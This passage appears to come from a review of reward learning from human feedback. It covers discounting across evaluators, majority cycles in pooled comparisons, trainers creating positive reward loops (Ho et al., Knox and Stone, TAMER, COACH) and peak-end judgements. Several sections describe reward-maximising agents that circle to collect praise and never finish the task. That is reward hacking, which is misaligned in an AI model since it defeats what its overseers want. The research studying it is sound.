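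The evidence on individuals is mixed. Jackson and Yariv cite preference reversals in rats and pigeons, which George Ainslie discussed in a 1975 article on impulsiveness. Models with such reversals fit data on saving and exercise well, but many people appear consistent in simple laboratory choices.

Part of the dispute is about what the experiments measure. A typical study asks people on a single day about a pair of rewards in the near future and a similar pair in the distant future. This tests stationarity, but not whether anyone would later abandon a plan. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, ran experiments that could distinguish stationarity from consistency over time. At least half of the participants were consistent over time, though only three-quarters of these made stationary choices. Among those who were inconsistent, about half had stationary preferences. A bias towards the present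 is therefore not enough to explain why people change their plans, since their tastes may differ between dates.

The same objection applies to an experiment on people who judge on behalf of others. Jackson and Yariv asked 60 participants to choose payoffs for groups whose members had assigned discount factors. In one question, an early payment was worth 105 to each of two members, while a larger, later one was worth 32 to the impatient member and 144 to the patient one. When both payments came one period later, the early one was worth 21 and 95, and the late one 6 and 130. Someone who maximises the total picks the early payment in the first case (210 against 176) and the late one in the second (136 against 116). Across several such questions, 75% of the participants showed a bias towards the present, and only one was fully consistent. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time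 invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that nobody had to revisit an earlier decision, so the results are strong evidence against stationarity but little evidence about whether people abandon their plans. Participants also didn't have to wait for the payments, because the periods were just token colours with different exchange rates.

### Letting the weights depend on the past

Pitis avoids this problem by dropping the assumption that the combined preferences ignore history. After every step, the robot multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. Three steps into the first example, Alice and Bob have weights of 0.729 and 0.125, or 85% and 15% of the total. Waiting is then worth 1.3 × (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5), or about 1.09. This is more than the reward of 1 the robot could take immediately, so it waits, as it planned to.

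This needs far less memory than storing the whole history. The state needs one extra number per party, which the robot multiplies at each step by the ratio of that party's discount factor to its own. If all the discount factors are constant, these numbers depend only on how much time has passed, so the state only needs to record the time.

Millner and Heal derive the same rule for a planner who maximises a weighted sum of utilities. They conclude that collective choices can be consistent if the planner is allowed to evaluate the future differently on different dates.

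One drawback is that the less patient party loses almost all influence. After ten steps, Alice's weight is about 357 times Bob's. Millner and Heal defend this with the example of twins who inherit equal shares. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A planner who returns to equal weights ten years later would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, which seems unfair because Ada has already enjoyed her share. The defence works best for a fixed group. Millner and Heal think it more realistic to expect later generations who inherit a decision to each apply their own weights afresh.

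Pitis similarly worries about letting the first decision-maker settle everything. He suggests a compromise called historical discounting, which blends the accumulated weights with fresh ones at each step and gives up some consistency. He tests it on a version of the work and play example in which the agent gradually comes to value occasional play. Keeping 90% of the accumulated weights at each step gives the first decision-maker a value of 3.105, out of a possible 3.200, while still letting later tastes take over.

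The theorem doesn't determine the robot's own discount, which Pitis calls a normative question. In practice, a reward learner would also have to know each person's discount factor and when discounting began, and comparing two short clips doesn't reveal either.

### Majority cycles

The robot in these examples had information about how much each person valued each outcome. A learner that pools comparisons has only people's choices, and this can cause a separate failure. Suppose three evaluators agree on the reward for every step and differ only in their discount factors, which are 0, 0.5 and 1. The table, adapted from an example by Jackson and Yariv, shows the return each evaluator assigns to three trajectories.

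| Trajectory | Step rewards | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Two of the three evaluators prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. Each evaluator's preferences fit a reward function perfectly, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Evaluators who discount equally but disagree about speed, quiet and safety can produce the same cycle, so agreeing on a discount factor would solve Pitis's problem but wouldn't prevent the cycle.

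Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that a single fitted reward function depends on which pairs the evaluators compared. In the earlier example of a cycle, all three trajectories get the same score if every pair appears equally often. If the dataset leaves out the comparison of A with B, the remaining data have A beating C and C beating B, each by two to one. Each result gives a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so A scores 1.39 above B. The model then predicts that A will beat B 80% of the time, although two-thirds of the evaluators prefer B. Leaving out A against C puts C on top instead, and leaving out B against C puts B on top.

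Pooling can also overrule a majority even when majority preferences form no cycle. Suppose three evaluators rank A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%. But if all five evaluators judge every pair, the best-fitting scores give B a 58% chance of beating A, because B's unanimous win over C raises its score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that reward learning respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

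*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under assumptions it calls mild, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of possible responses to a prompt grows. This includes cycles confined to bad responses, which would do little harm. Some methods avoid the problem by dropping the single score. Others keep scores but don't pool everyone's preferences. For example, the method in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts users into groups with similar preferences and fits one reward function to each group.

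## Do the rewards people give step by step add up to the behaviour they want?

The most direct way to get a reward function from a person is to let them reward each step as it happens. The learner can then add up the rewards instead of inferring hidden scores. But if people don't mean their praise and criticism as rewards to be added up, the behaviour that collects the most reward may not be the behaviour they want.

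### How praise can create a loop

Suppose an owner is teaching a dog to walk into the house. The owner gives +1 for every move towards the door and −0.5 for every move away from it. The dog is one step from the door, and its discount factor is 0.9. If it goes in, it gets +1 and the task ends. If it steps back and then forward again, it gets −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4 and is back where it started. Doing this forever is worth

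0.4 + 0.81 × 0.4 + 0.81² × 0.4 + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.1

The factor is 0.81 because each round trip takes two steps. A dog that maximises reward will therefore never go in, even though the owner praised every right move and criticised every wrong one.

This is a positive reward cycle, a series of steps that returns to its starting state and has a total reward above zero. Whether it does harm depends on how far into the future the learner counts rewards.

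| Discount factor | Going in | Stepping back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | No limit |

The loop becomes the better option at a discount factor of about 0.82. With γ = 0.9, the owner could prevent the loop by giving more than 2.1 for entering the house, or by criticising wrong moves more harshly. If a wrong move earns −1, the round trip is worth −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, which removes the incentive to loop. With γ = 1, repeating a positive cycle eventually outweighs any finite bonus for entering, so the owner has to change the rewards so that the cycle's total is no longer positive.

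Ng, Harada and Russell gave a general recipe for this in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards each step by the change in potential. Over a route from s₀ to sₙ, everything in between cancels:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

When each step's reward is the change in potential Φ, the rewards around a loop sum to zero because the loop ends where it began. With discounting, the reward for a step becomes γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state). If the potential is zero at the door, every route from s₀ has a discounted total of −Φ(s₀), whether it ends at the door or circles forever, so these rewards favour neither finishing nor circling. Designers use them as hints on top of another reward, such as a bonus for arriving, because adding them doesn't change the ranking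 of policies under that reward.

If the potential is minus the number of moves to the door and there is no discounting, the dog gets +1 for a move towards the door and −1 for a move away. An evaluator in the first section scored the courier's moves this way, so the direct route and the detour both totalled +3. If people always penalised undoing a step by as much as they had rewarded the step, a learner could not gain net reward by going in loops.

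### Dogs that never reach the house

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people give rewards like this. Thirty-nine people recruited online watched virtual dogs move on a three-by-three grid. A path ran from the bottom left corner up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four tiles were a garden that the dogs had to stay out of. Participants responded to each move on a slider that ran from a mild shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats, which the researchers scored from −1 to 1. The 24 trials covered every possible move, and each showed a different dog, so participants had no earlier behaviour to take into account.

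The researchers then added up each person's ratings around a loop of six moves. The loop goes up twice and right along the path, down twice through the garden, and left back to the start, without entering the house. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, and the average was +1.20.

Making punishments as large as rewards would not have fixed this. Four of the six moves in the loop are right (three along the path and one out of the garden) and two are wrong, so a person who gives +1 for each right move and −1 for each wrong one gives a total of +2 per loop. With γ = 0.9, circling forever is then worth about 4.1 from the start, compared with 3.4 for going straight to the house. For the sum to be zero, each punishment would have to be twice as large as each reward.

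Seventeen participants rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones. Another 17 rewarded almost any step that stayed on the path, including steps away from the house, so a dog could collect praise by walking back and forth. Five fitted neither group. Most of the second group had mentioned going to the house when they described the task beforehand, so they probably understood it. Only one participant gave ratings suited to a dog that maximises reward.

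About nine in ten participants said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. So most participants did not assume that dogs care only about the next treat, which is the assumption that would make the loops harmless.

Rating isolated moves by different dogs is artificial, so Ho and colleagues had another 37 people train one dog over eight game days. The dog followed a script whatever they did. It improved gradually, performed perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the loop on day eight. Of the 37 people, 24 still gave the loop a positive total, and the average total was +0.67.

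*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), includes these two experiments and adds several more. One tested whether mixing treats and words on the slider had confused people. Of the 40 people who could give only physical responses, such as a tap or a biscuit, 36 created at least one positive cycle, as did 35 of the 40 who could only scold or praise.

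Another experiment gave 41 people more time to wean the dog off rewards. After seven perfect days in a row, the average total around the loop fell to +0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This weakens the case that people always create loops, at least for this loop. But the participants were still rewarding moves along the path, and Ho and colleagues point out that a teacher who wanted to remove the loop could easily have made its total negative.

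The same move from the same tile earned less praise on later days, so no reward function based only on the dog's position and move can reproduce the ratings.

### Teaching a learner that exploits the rewards

A scripted dog can't take advantage of a loop, so its teacher never sees the consequences. Ho and colleagues therefore ran three experiments, each with 180 people, in which learning algorithms controlled the dog. Four of the six algorithms maximised the discounted sum of rewards. The other two treated each response as evidence about which action the teacher considered correct.

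These last two algorithms start with a list of policies the teacher might have in mind. After the teacher gives a response f between −1 and 1, they multiply the odds of the policies that include the dog's action, relative to those that don't, by e²ᶠ. A treat (f = 1) multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and a scolding (f = −0.5) divides them by about 2.7. If the teacher does nothing, the odds stay the same. Because this kind of learner never adds up treats, collecting more of them by walking in circles has no benefit.

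People taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path, but they were significantly more successful at teaching the whole task to the learners that treated feedback as evidence. The reward maximisers often stayed out of the house and kept collecting praise. Among these maximisers, the ones that planned ahead with a map of the grid completed the task less often than the ones that learned by trial and error, which suggests that better maximising made the problem worse.

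The reward maximisers were able to learn the task. All six algorithms did so when simulated teachers gave a large reward for entering the house and moderate punishments for going into the garden or walking backwards. The human teachers could have changed to a similar strategy, but they cut their rewards for path moves no more when the learner was exploiting them than when it wasn't. In the first of the three experiments, they even gave the planning algorithms slightly larger rewards for these moves than they gave the trial-and-error ones. Results were similar when the dogs made no random moves, and when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on the carpet.

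Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards mainly to communicate whether an action is right. The evidence is good for this task, but all the experiments used the same small grid, which the researchers had designed to separate reward as a signal from reward as an incentive. When a learner makes only one choice, praising the right action works equally well as either. The second style of rating in the first experiment also doesn't quite fit the conclusion, because people who rated this way praised steps that were permissible but wrong for the task.

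### Discounting and tasks that end

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same problem with people teaching robots and game-playing programs. Of the 46 trainers they reviewed from two earlier studies, 45 had given more positive than negative reward, and the other had given equal amounts. Some had mostly praised Tetris programs that could barely clear a line.

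Next they took recorded feedback from 19 people who had taught a simulated car to rock back and forth until it could climb a hill. They fitted a reward model to each person's feedback and trained new agents on it with various discount factors (γ). With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. As γ rose, the agents collected more predicted human reward but did worse at the task. However, the original trainers had taught an agent with γ = 0 and might have given different feedback to one that took future reward into account.

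A further experiment dealt with this by having people train agents live. They taught a robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells, using one key for reward and another for punishment, with a discount factor γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success again fell as γ rose. Of the 42 trainers in the analysis, 35 (83%) created at least one positive cycle. Some adapted, and when γ was 0.99 or 1, most trainers gave more punishment than reward. One person training with γ = 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. But half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive cycle.

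If trainers gave only punishment, there would be no positive cycles, and the robot would lose less reward by finishing quickly. Knox and Stone reject this approach because it assumes that every way of ending the task is good. If the grid also contains a pit closer than the water, the robot can end the punishment soonest by jumping into the pit.

Their alternative is to make the task continuing. When the robot reaches the water, it goes back to the start and carries on, so success no longer ends its reward. In the dog example, suppose the owner carries the dog back to the start whenever it enters the house. A dog that makes every move correctly now earns +1 per step forever, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, compared with 2.1 for the loop.

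This also explains why generous praise does less damage in a continuing task. If a trainer adds a constant c to the reward for every step, every policy gains the same amount, c / (1 − γ), and the ranking doesn't change. In a task that ends, policies that stay in the task longer collect c more often.

With the continuing version of the grid, the success rate was about the same for all discount factors below 1, and highest for 0.99. After training, Knox and Stone blocked the best path near the water. Of the 19 agents successfully trained with γ = 0.99, nine found another way to the goal, compared with only one agent trained with γ = 0.9, one with γ = 1, and none with a discount factor below 0.9. The feedback had taught some of the far-sighted agents where the goal was, as well as which moves to make.

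The repair depends on the agent working out the value of every state. That is easy with 30 cells, but in large tasks algorithms mostly update the values of states near the agent's current position. Praise then makes familiar places look better to the agent than unexplored ones, so it stays near them. With such an algorithm, the robot took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 when the algorithm updated every cell. Knox and Stone therefore recommend short-sighted learning for current applications and continuing tasks for research.

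### Learning rules that don't add up the feedback

The most short-sighted approach is their earlier algorithm, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). It learns to predict the feedback a person would give for each action in the current state and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. The dog at the door compares +1 for going in with −0.5 for stepping back, and goes in. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER divides each piece of feedback among several recent actions.

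TAMER relies on the trainer to know which action is best in the long run and to give feedback on that basis in each situation. Because the agent doesn't plan ahead itself, it won't repeat a loop of actions to collect more reward. But it learns only how to act in each state, so if something blocks its usual route, the trainer may have to teach it a new one.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) introduced, uses a different interpretation. It treats feedback as the advantage of an action over the agent's current behaviour:

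A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the expected return from following the current policy from s. This advantage differs from the one in the courier example, which compared each action with the best one available.

For example, suppose the courier has a choice between a right move and a wrong one that leads to 2 less total reward, and will act optimally afterwards. If the courier chooses at random, the right move has an advantage of +1 and the wrong one −1. If the courier already picks the right move 90% of the time, the advantages are +0.2 and −1.8. If the courier always picks it, the advantages are 0 and −2. A trainer who gives feedback like this praises the right move less as the courier improves, and not at all once the courier always picks it.

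This would explain why people's rewards faded as the virtual dog improved. It explains less well why they were still giving rewards after seven perfect days, when the advantage of the right move should have been zero.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) gives the update rule in a simple form. If the person's response to action a in state s is f, which is −1, 0 or 1, the algorithm changes the parameters θ of its policy π in the direction

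f × ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more likely, so praise makes the action more frequent and criticism makes it less frequent. To match each response to the right action, the algorithm assumes a fixed reaction time. The original version used 0.2 seconds, while a delay of just over a second worked for the deep-learning version's trainers.

Feedback of this kind doesn't reward loops. While an agent's policy stays fixed, its advantages average to zero in every state, because V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions it takes. If advantages are measured against the best policy, none is above zero, so no loop can have a positive total. Regret, which Knox and colleagues use to explain comparisons between segments, is the sum of these shortfalls.

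### What happens if the trainer means something else?

A designer usually doesn't know which kind of feedback a trainer will give. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed three possibilities: the reward for the latest step, a 1 for a right action or 0 for a wrong one, and the action's advantage over current behaviour. They also proposed a variant of the algorithm, E-COACH, which gives less weight to feedback that arrives later in an episode.

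| Feedback | COACH | E-COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the step | May settle on a worse policy | Converges, perhaps only to a local optimum or saddle point | Fails because it ignores later rewards |
| Right or wrong | May settle on a worse policy | Converges, if the task never ends | Works if it explores enough |
| Advantage | Should converge | Converges | Uncertain, because the feedback keeps changing |

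COACH has trouble with the first two kinds because it doesn't discount. Shah and colleagues give an example in which going right earns 10 immediately, while going left earns 4 and then 10. With a discount factor γ, going left is better only if 4 + 10γ is more than 10, so γ has to be above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it goes left whatever the actual value of γ.

E-COACH works with advantage feedback because later advantages average zero under the current policy. The expected update therefore depends only on the advantage of the present action, which is what the algorithm needs to improve the policy.

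The proof for right-or-wrong feedback works only if the task goes on forever, because only then does an agent that always does the right thing earn 1 + γ + γ² + …, which no other behaviour can beat. If the task ends at the door, the dog gets 1 for going in, but with γ = 0.9 it gets 0.9 / 0.19, or about 4.7, for stepping back (0) and forward (1) forever. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover tasks like the ones in which people created loops, unless the designer changes them so that they never end.

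All three results also assume that the trainer follows the same rule throughout, so none of them applies to a person who signals right and wrong on the first day and praises only improvement on the second.

### Ratings that drift

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined how stable people's ratings are in more complicated tasks. They used recordings of 50 people who had rated agents continuously, on a scale from −1 to 1, for five minutes in a bowling game and ten minutes each in a treasure hunt and a game of hide and seek. To find clips that looked alike, they used an image-recognition model to convert each short clip into a list of numbers. Clips with similar numbers often had very different ratings, especially in the two longer tasks. In some examples, one evaluator gave clearly different scores to nearly identical moments at least 100 time steps apart.

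Ji and Chen's explanation is that evaluators' standards rise during training. An evaluator may at first praise an agent for exploring and later criticise it for not heading to the treasure. This would fit the idea that people rate improvement, but such differences could also come from tiredness, distraction, slow reactions, or evaluators taking into account events just before the clip. The evidence consists of plots and example images, with no measure of how much of the variation each cause explains.

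To remedy this, they compare only ratings that people gave close together in time. Ten consecutive ratings, which cover about five seconds, give 45 comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. They then train a reward model on these comparisons with the usual logistic rule. In a second version, the reward models of all 50 evaluators vote on each pair, and the share of votes becomes the training label.

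With data from the 15 evaluators who scored highest on cognitive tests, the first version trained better agents than a model that predicted the raw ratings. With data from all 50, it did slightly worse than that model in the treasure hunt. The voting version performed best in all three tasks with either group, and in the treasure hunt and hide and seek it beat an expert-designed reward function. Removing either the five-second windows or the ties made the first version worse.

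These results show that ratings contain useful information about which of two nearby moments is better, even when the overall level of the ratings drifts. But the comparisons can't show whether the reward for an ordinary step should be above or below zero. All the clips are the same length, so adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change any comparison. In a task that ends at the goal, that constant can determine whether the agent finishes or keeps going round in circles.

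## Do people judge an experience by adding up its moments?

Learning a reward function from ratings of whole trajectories or comparisons of segments assumes that evaluators add up the rewards of the individual steps. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption about pain and pleasure. They ask people how they feel from moment to moment, then how the whole episode was, and check whether the overall rating resembles a sum of the momentary ones.

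### Choosing more pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) paid 32 male students to hold a hand in painfully cold water. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way, but the students then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters, without telling them, warmed the water to about 15 °C. Most students found the extra 30 seconds less painful but still unpleasant. After both trials, the students chose which one to repeat.

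The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus some more, so anyone minimising total pain would have picked the short one. Yet 22 of the 32 students picked the long one. The students had also turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no relief. In a repeat without the dial, 24 of 37 new participants chose the long trial, so the dial did not cause the result.

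Kahneman and his colleagues explain such choices with the peak-end rule, which says that people remember an episode roughly as the average of its most intense moment and its last one. Suppose someone rates their discomfort once a minute, giving 8, 8, 8 in one episode and 8, 8, 8, 5 in another.

| Way of judging | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all moments | 24 | 29 |
| Average of all moments | 8 | 7.25 |
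| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6.5 |

The longer episode is worse if people add up the discomfort of each moment, but better if they average it, whether over all the moments or over just the peak and the end. The cold-water result is therefore good evidence against adding, but it doesn't show that people judge an experience by its peak and end.

Most students knew which trial had lasted longer, but their answers about duration had almost no relation to their choices (a correlation of 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match). Kahneman and colleagues call choosing the longer trial a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept their hand in the water.

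### When duration hardly counts

*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) tested duration more directly. In the study, 32 students watched short, plotless films of subjects such as a puppy playing or an amputation. Each student saw some films in a short version and others in a version about three times as long. They moved a slider during each film to show how they felt, then rated the whole film afterwards.

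*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) reports that the final ratings correlated with the peak-end average at 0.77 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. After controlling for this average, the correlations with duration were 0.06 and −0.02. In a second study, 96 people ranked the films, and duration mattered even less to those who ranked them from memory.

Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. They asked patients to report their pain every minute during the examinations, which lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. Patients' later ratings of the total pain had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average and only 0.03 with duration.

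They then ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination, which was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before. These patients remembered the procedure as less bad. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the extra minute was assigned at random.

### Saving the best for last

The order of events matters too. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard students about free dinners. Among those who preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they were asked about having both dinners, one in a month and the other a month later, 57% put the French dinner second.

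No single discount factor fits both majorities. If the French dinner is worth F and the Greek one G, preferring the French one sooner requires γ below 1. Preferring the Greek one first requires G + γF to exceed F + γG, which happens only if γ is above 1.

The preference for improvement depends on whether events seem to belong together. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 museum visitors to schedule a weekend with an irritating aunt and another with friends. 90% put the aunt first when the weekends were consecutive, but only 52% did when they were half a year apart.

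People also like to spread good things out. When 37 Yale students chose when to have a French dinner over three weekends, most chose the second weekend over the first. When a lobster dinner already filled the third weekend, 54% chose the first weekend for the French dinner. The lobster dinner was the same whichever they chose, so under separability it should not have affected their choice.

Loewenstein and Prelec propose a formula with two terms besides the total:

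V = Σuₜ + βΣdₜ + σΣ|dₜ|

Here uₜ is the utility of period t, and dₜ is the utility the person would have received by the end of that period if the total had been spread evenly, minus what they had actually received by then. A positive β favours sequences that improve, and a negative σ penalises uneven ones. Suppose a dinner at home is worth 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster dinner 2, with β = 0.1 and σ = −0.3.

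| Third weekend | French dinner first | French dinner second |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Lobster | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The formula reproduces the reversal, but dₜ depends on the whole sequence, including later weekends. A reward function that takes only the present weekend as input lacks this information.

### When the total should be an integral

We need a standard for the correct total before we can call a remembered judgement a mistake, and *Back to Bentham?* supplies one. It starts from instant utility, which is how good or bad a moment feels, with zero for a neutral moment. Kahneman and colleagues then set three conditions on the total utility of an experience.

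| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Neutral time | Adding a stretch that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged |
| Better moments | Raising the instant utility of any moment never lowers the total |
| Better parts | Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole |

Given a technical condition about continuity, these hold exactly when the total ranks experiences by

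∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t and v is a function that never decreases and has v(0) = 0. The function v is needed because a rating of 8 may be more than twice as bad as a rating of 4.

In the proof, Kahneman and colleagues divide the experience into equal intervals. The better-parts condition implies that the total is a sum with one term for each interval. The neutral-time condition implies that a pleasant hour followed by a neutral one is as good as the reverse, since each is as good as the pleasant hour alone. Every term must therefore follow the same formula, wherever its interval comes in the sequence. As the intervals shrink, the sum becomes an integral. The order of moments therefore doesn't matter, and later moments aren't discounted.

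People who prefer the long cold-water trial break at least one condition. Adding 30 neutral seconds to the short trial should change nothing, and making those seconds painful can't improve the total. These two changes turn the short trial into the long one, so the long trial can't be better.

The peak-end rule violates the neutral-time condition, because adding a neutral minute to 8, 8, 8 halves the score from 8 to 4. It also violates the better-parts condition. An episode of 4, 4 scores 4 and is less bad than 9, 1, which scores 5. Putting a minute of 9 in front of both reverses the ranking, since 9, 4, 4 scores 6.5 and 9, 9, 1 scores 5. This is the same kind of failure as with the plant, where watering in the morning reversed the owner's preference for the evening. The rule does satisfy the better-moments condition, at least for episodes that are unpleasant throughout, because easing a moment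 can't raise either the peak or the end.

In the dinner example, however, people who save the best for last may be maximising the integral. If looking forward to the French restaurant makes the weeks before it more pleasant, that pleasure is part of the instant utility of those weeks. Kahneman and colleagues accept that the value of an activity depends on what came before. For example, whether a strenuous walk or a book is better in the afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer. They expect the morning's effect to be reflected in how the afternoon feels. A robot's reward function scores states and actions instead of feelings, so it can capture such effects only if the state records the relevant past.

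### The question matters

Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, object that choosing the longer episode doesn't prove that people ignore duration. A person could score an episode by adding up the pain in every minute and then adding the last change in pain. Minute-by-minute ratings of 2, 5, 8 would score 15 + 3 = 18, and 2, 5, 8, 4 would score 19 − 4 = 15. This person would prefer the longer episode because its pain score is lower, even though they count every minute.

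They also suspect that people leave out duration because of how they understand the question. If a colleague asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was, a helpful answer describes a typical day. Calling a mediocre trip wonderful because it lasted two weeks would mislead someone planning a weekend there.

To test this, Ariely and Loewenstein played people annoying sounds that lasted 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds and asked about them in four ways. The table shows how strongly duration affected their answers, as a standardised regression coefficient.

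| Question | Weight of duration |
|---|---|
| How annoying was the sound overall? | 0.12 |
| How much would you have to be paid to hear it again? | 0.33 |
| How annoying was it compared with a standard sound? | 0.27 |
| Would you rather hear this sound or the standard again? | 0.30 |

In the first format, the peak and the end had weights of about 0.4 each. In the other three, duration mattered roughly as much as the peak and the end. The four formats were tested in separate experiments with students from two universities, so differences between the groups might have contributed to these results, but one of the largest contrasts was between two groups from the same university. The preference for sounds that became quieter towards the end was significant in all four formats.

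*Back to Bentham?* mentions a similar contrast from unpublished experiments. People who chose between written descriptions of a long and a short episode almost always avoided the one with extra pain, whereas most people who rated such descriptions one at a time followed the peak-end rule. For reward learning, this favours comparisons over ratings if the evaluator can see the difference between the options. People in the cold-water experiment also made a choice, but by asking themselves which memory they disliked less.

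People can take an experience's duration into account without adding up its moments. In experiments by Schreiber and Kahneman, which Ariely and Loewenstein describe, people rated longer unpleasant sounds as worse, but extra time worsened the ratings by the same amount whether the sound was loud or soft. If people were adding up moments, an extra second of a loud sound should have worsened the rating more than an extra second of a soft one.

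### Replications and longer episodes

The peak-end rule has predicted people's overall judgements well. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end score and the overall judgement. Duration had essentially no effect. The peak-end score predicted judgements better than the first moment, the least intense moment or the trend.

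However, it did about as well as the plain average of all the moments. The average and the undiscounted sum rank episodes of equal length in the same way. If evaluators judge by the average, a reward learner based on the sum will therefore predict their preferences correctly when all the clips are equally long, but can be wrong when the lengths vary.

Some later experiments also cast doubt on the special role of endings. They reproduced the usual results but found evidence that those results came from processes other than extra weight on the last moment.

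Kahneman and colleagues point out that the classic experiments used short episodes in which people were passive and felt either good or bad throughout. A game or a working day consists of many events, and its peak and the end of each part are harder to identify. Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *PREFAB* when they looked for a quicker way to record players' emotions during video games. Normally, players watch a recording of the whole game and label their feelings throughout. In the new method, a model predicts where the feelings changed sharply, players label only those stretches, and the software fills in the rest. To apply the peak-end rule, Moon and colleagues assume that each sharp change is both the peak of a new event and the end of the last one, an assumption they call naïve.

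In a study with 25 people, the method reduced mental workload without lowering the quality of the labels. This suggests that a few moments can be enough to reconstruct how feelings changed over time. The study didn't test whether those same moments determine how a player judges the whole game.

### From feeling pain to watching a robot

Evaluators in reward learning usually watch someone or something else and don't feel the consequences, but this difference alone doesn't eliminate the peak-end rule. In a study that Kahneman and colleagues summarise, Varey and Kahneman showed people a series of discomfort ratings that had supposedly come from another person. The peak and the end together explained 94% of the variation in how bad people thought the episode was, and duration explained another 3%. People judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. Doctors and nurses who rated the pain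 of colonoscopy patients also gave most weight to the worst and final moments.

These observers were still judging how an experience felt, whereas a robot's task has a goal. The courier's direct route has rewards of −1, −1 and +9, so most of its return comes from the last step. An evaluator who cares mainly about whether the parcel arrived is consistent with this reward function. An evaluator who gives heavy weight to one terrible moment can also be consistent, if a collision has a reward of −100. The peak-end rule gives a different result from a sum when the courier has a second, equally bad collision, which lowers the sum by another 100 but leaves the peak unchanged.

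Giving extra weight to the end of a segment is harder to fit with a reward function when the segment ends only because someone cut the video there. Suppose the courier makes a wrong move and then two right ones in one segment, and two right moves and then a wrong one in another. If both segments start in the same cell, they end in the same cell and each has a return of −3. An evaluator who prefers the first because it improves is using something that the courier's reward function leaves out. If the segments ended in different cells, though, an evaluator could reasonably prefer the one that finished closer to the goal.

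People may not treat such a cut as an ending. In an earlier experiment by Fredrickson, pairs of strangers talked for three half-hour sessions. Participants who thought the conversation was over judged the relationship largely by how they had felt in the last session. Fredrickson and Kahneman report that this link was completely absent among those who expected to continue on another day. An evaluator who knows a clip comes from the middle of a longer task might likewise give its last second no special weight, but these studies did not test that.

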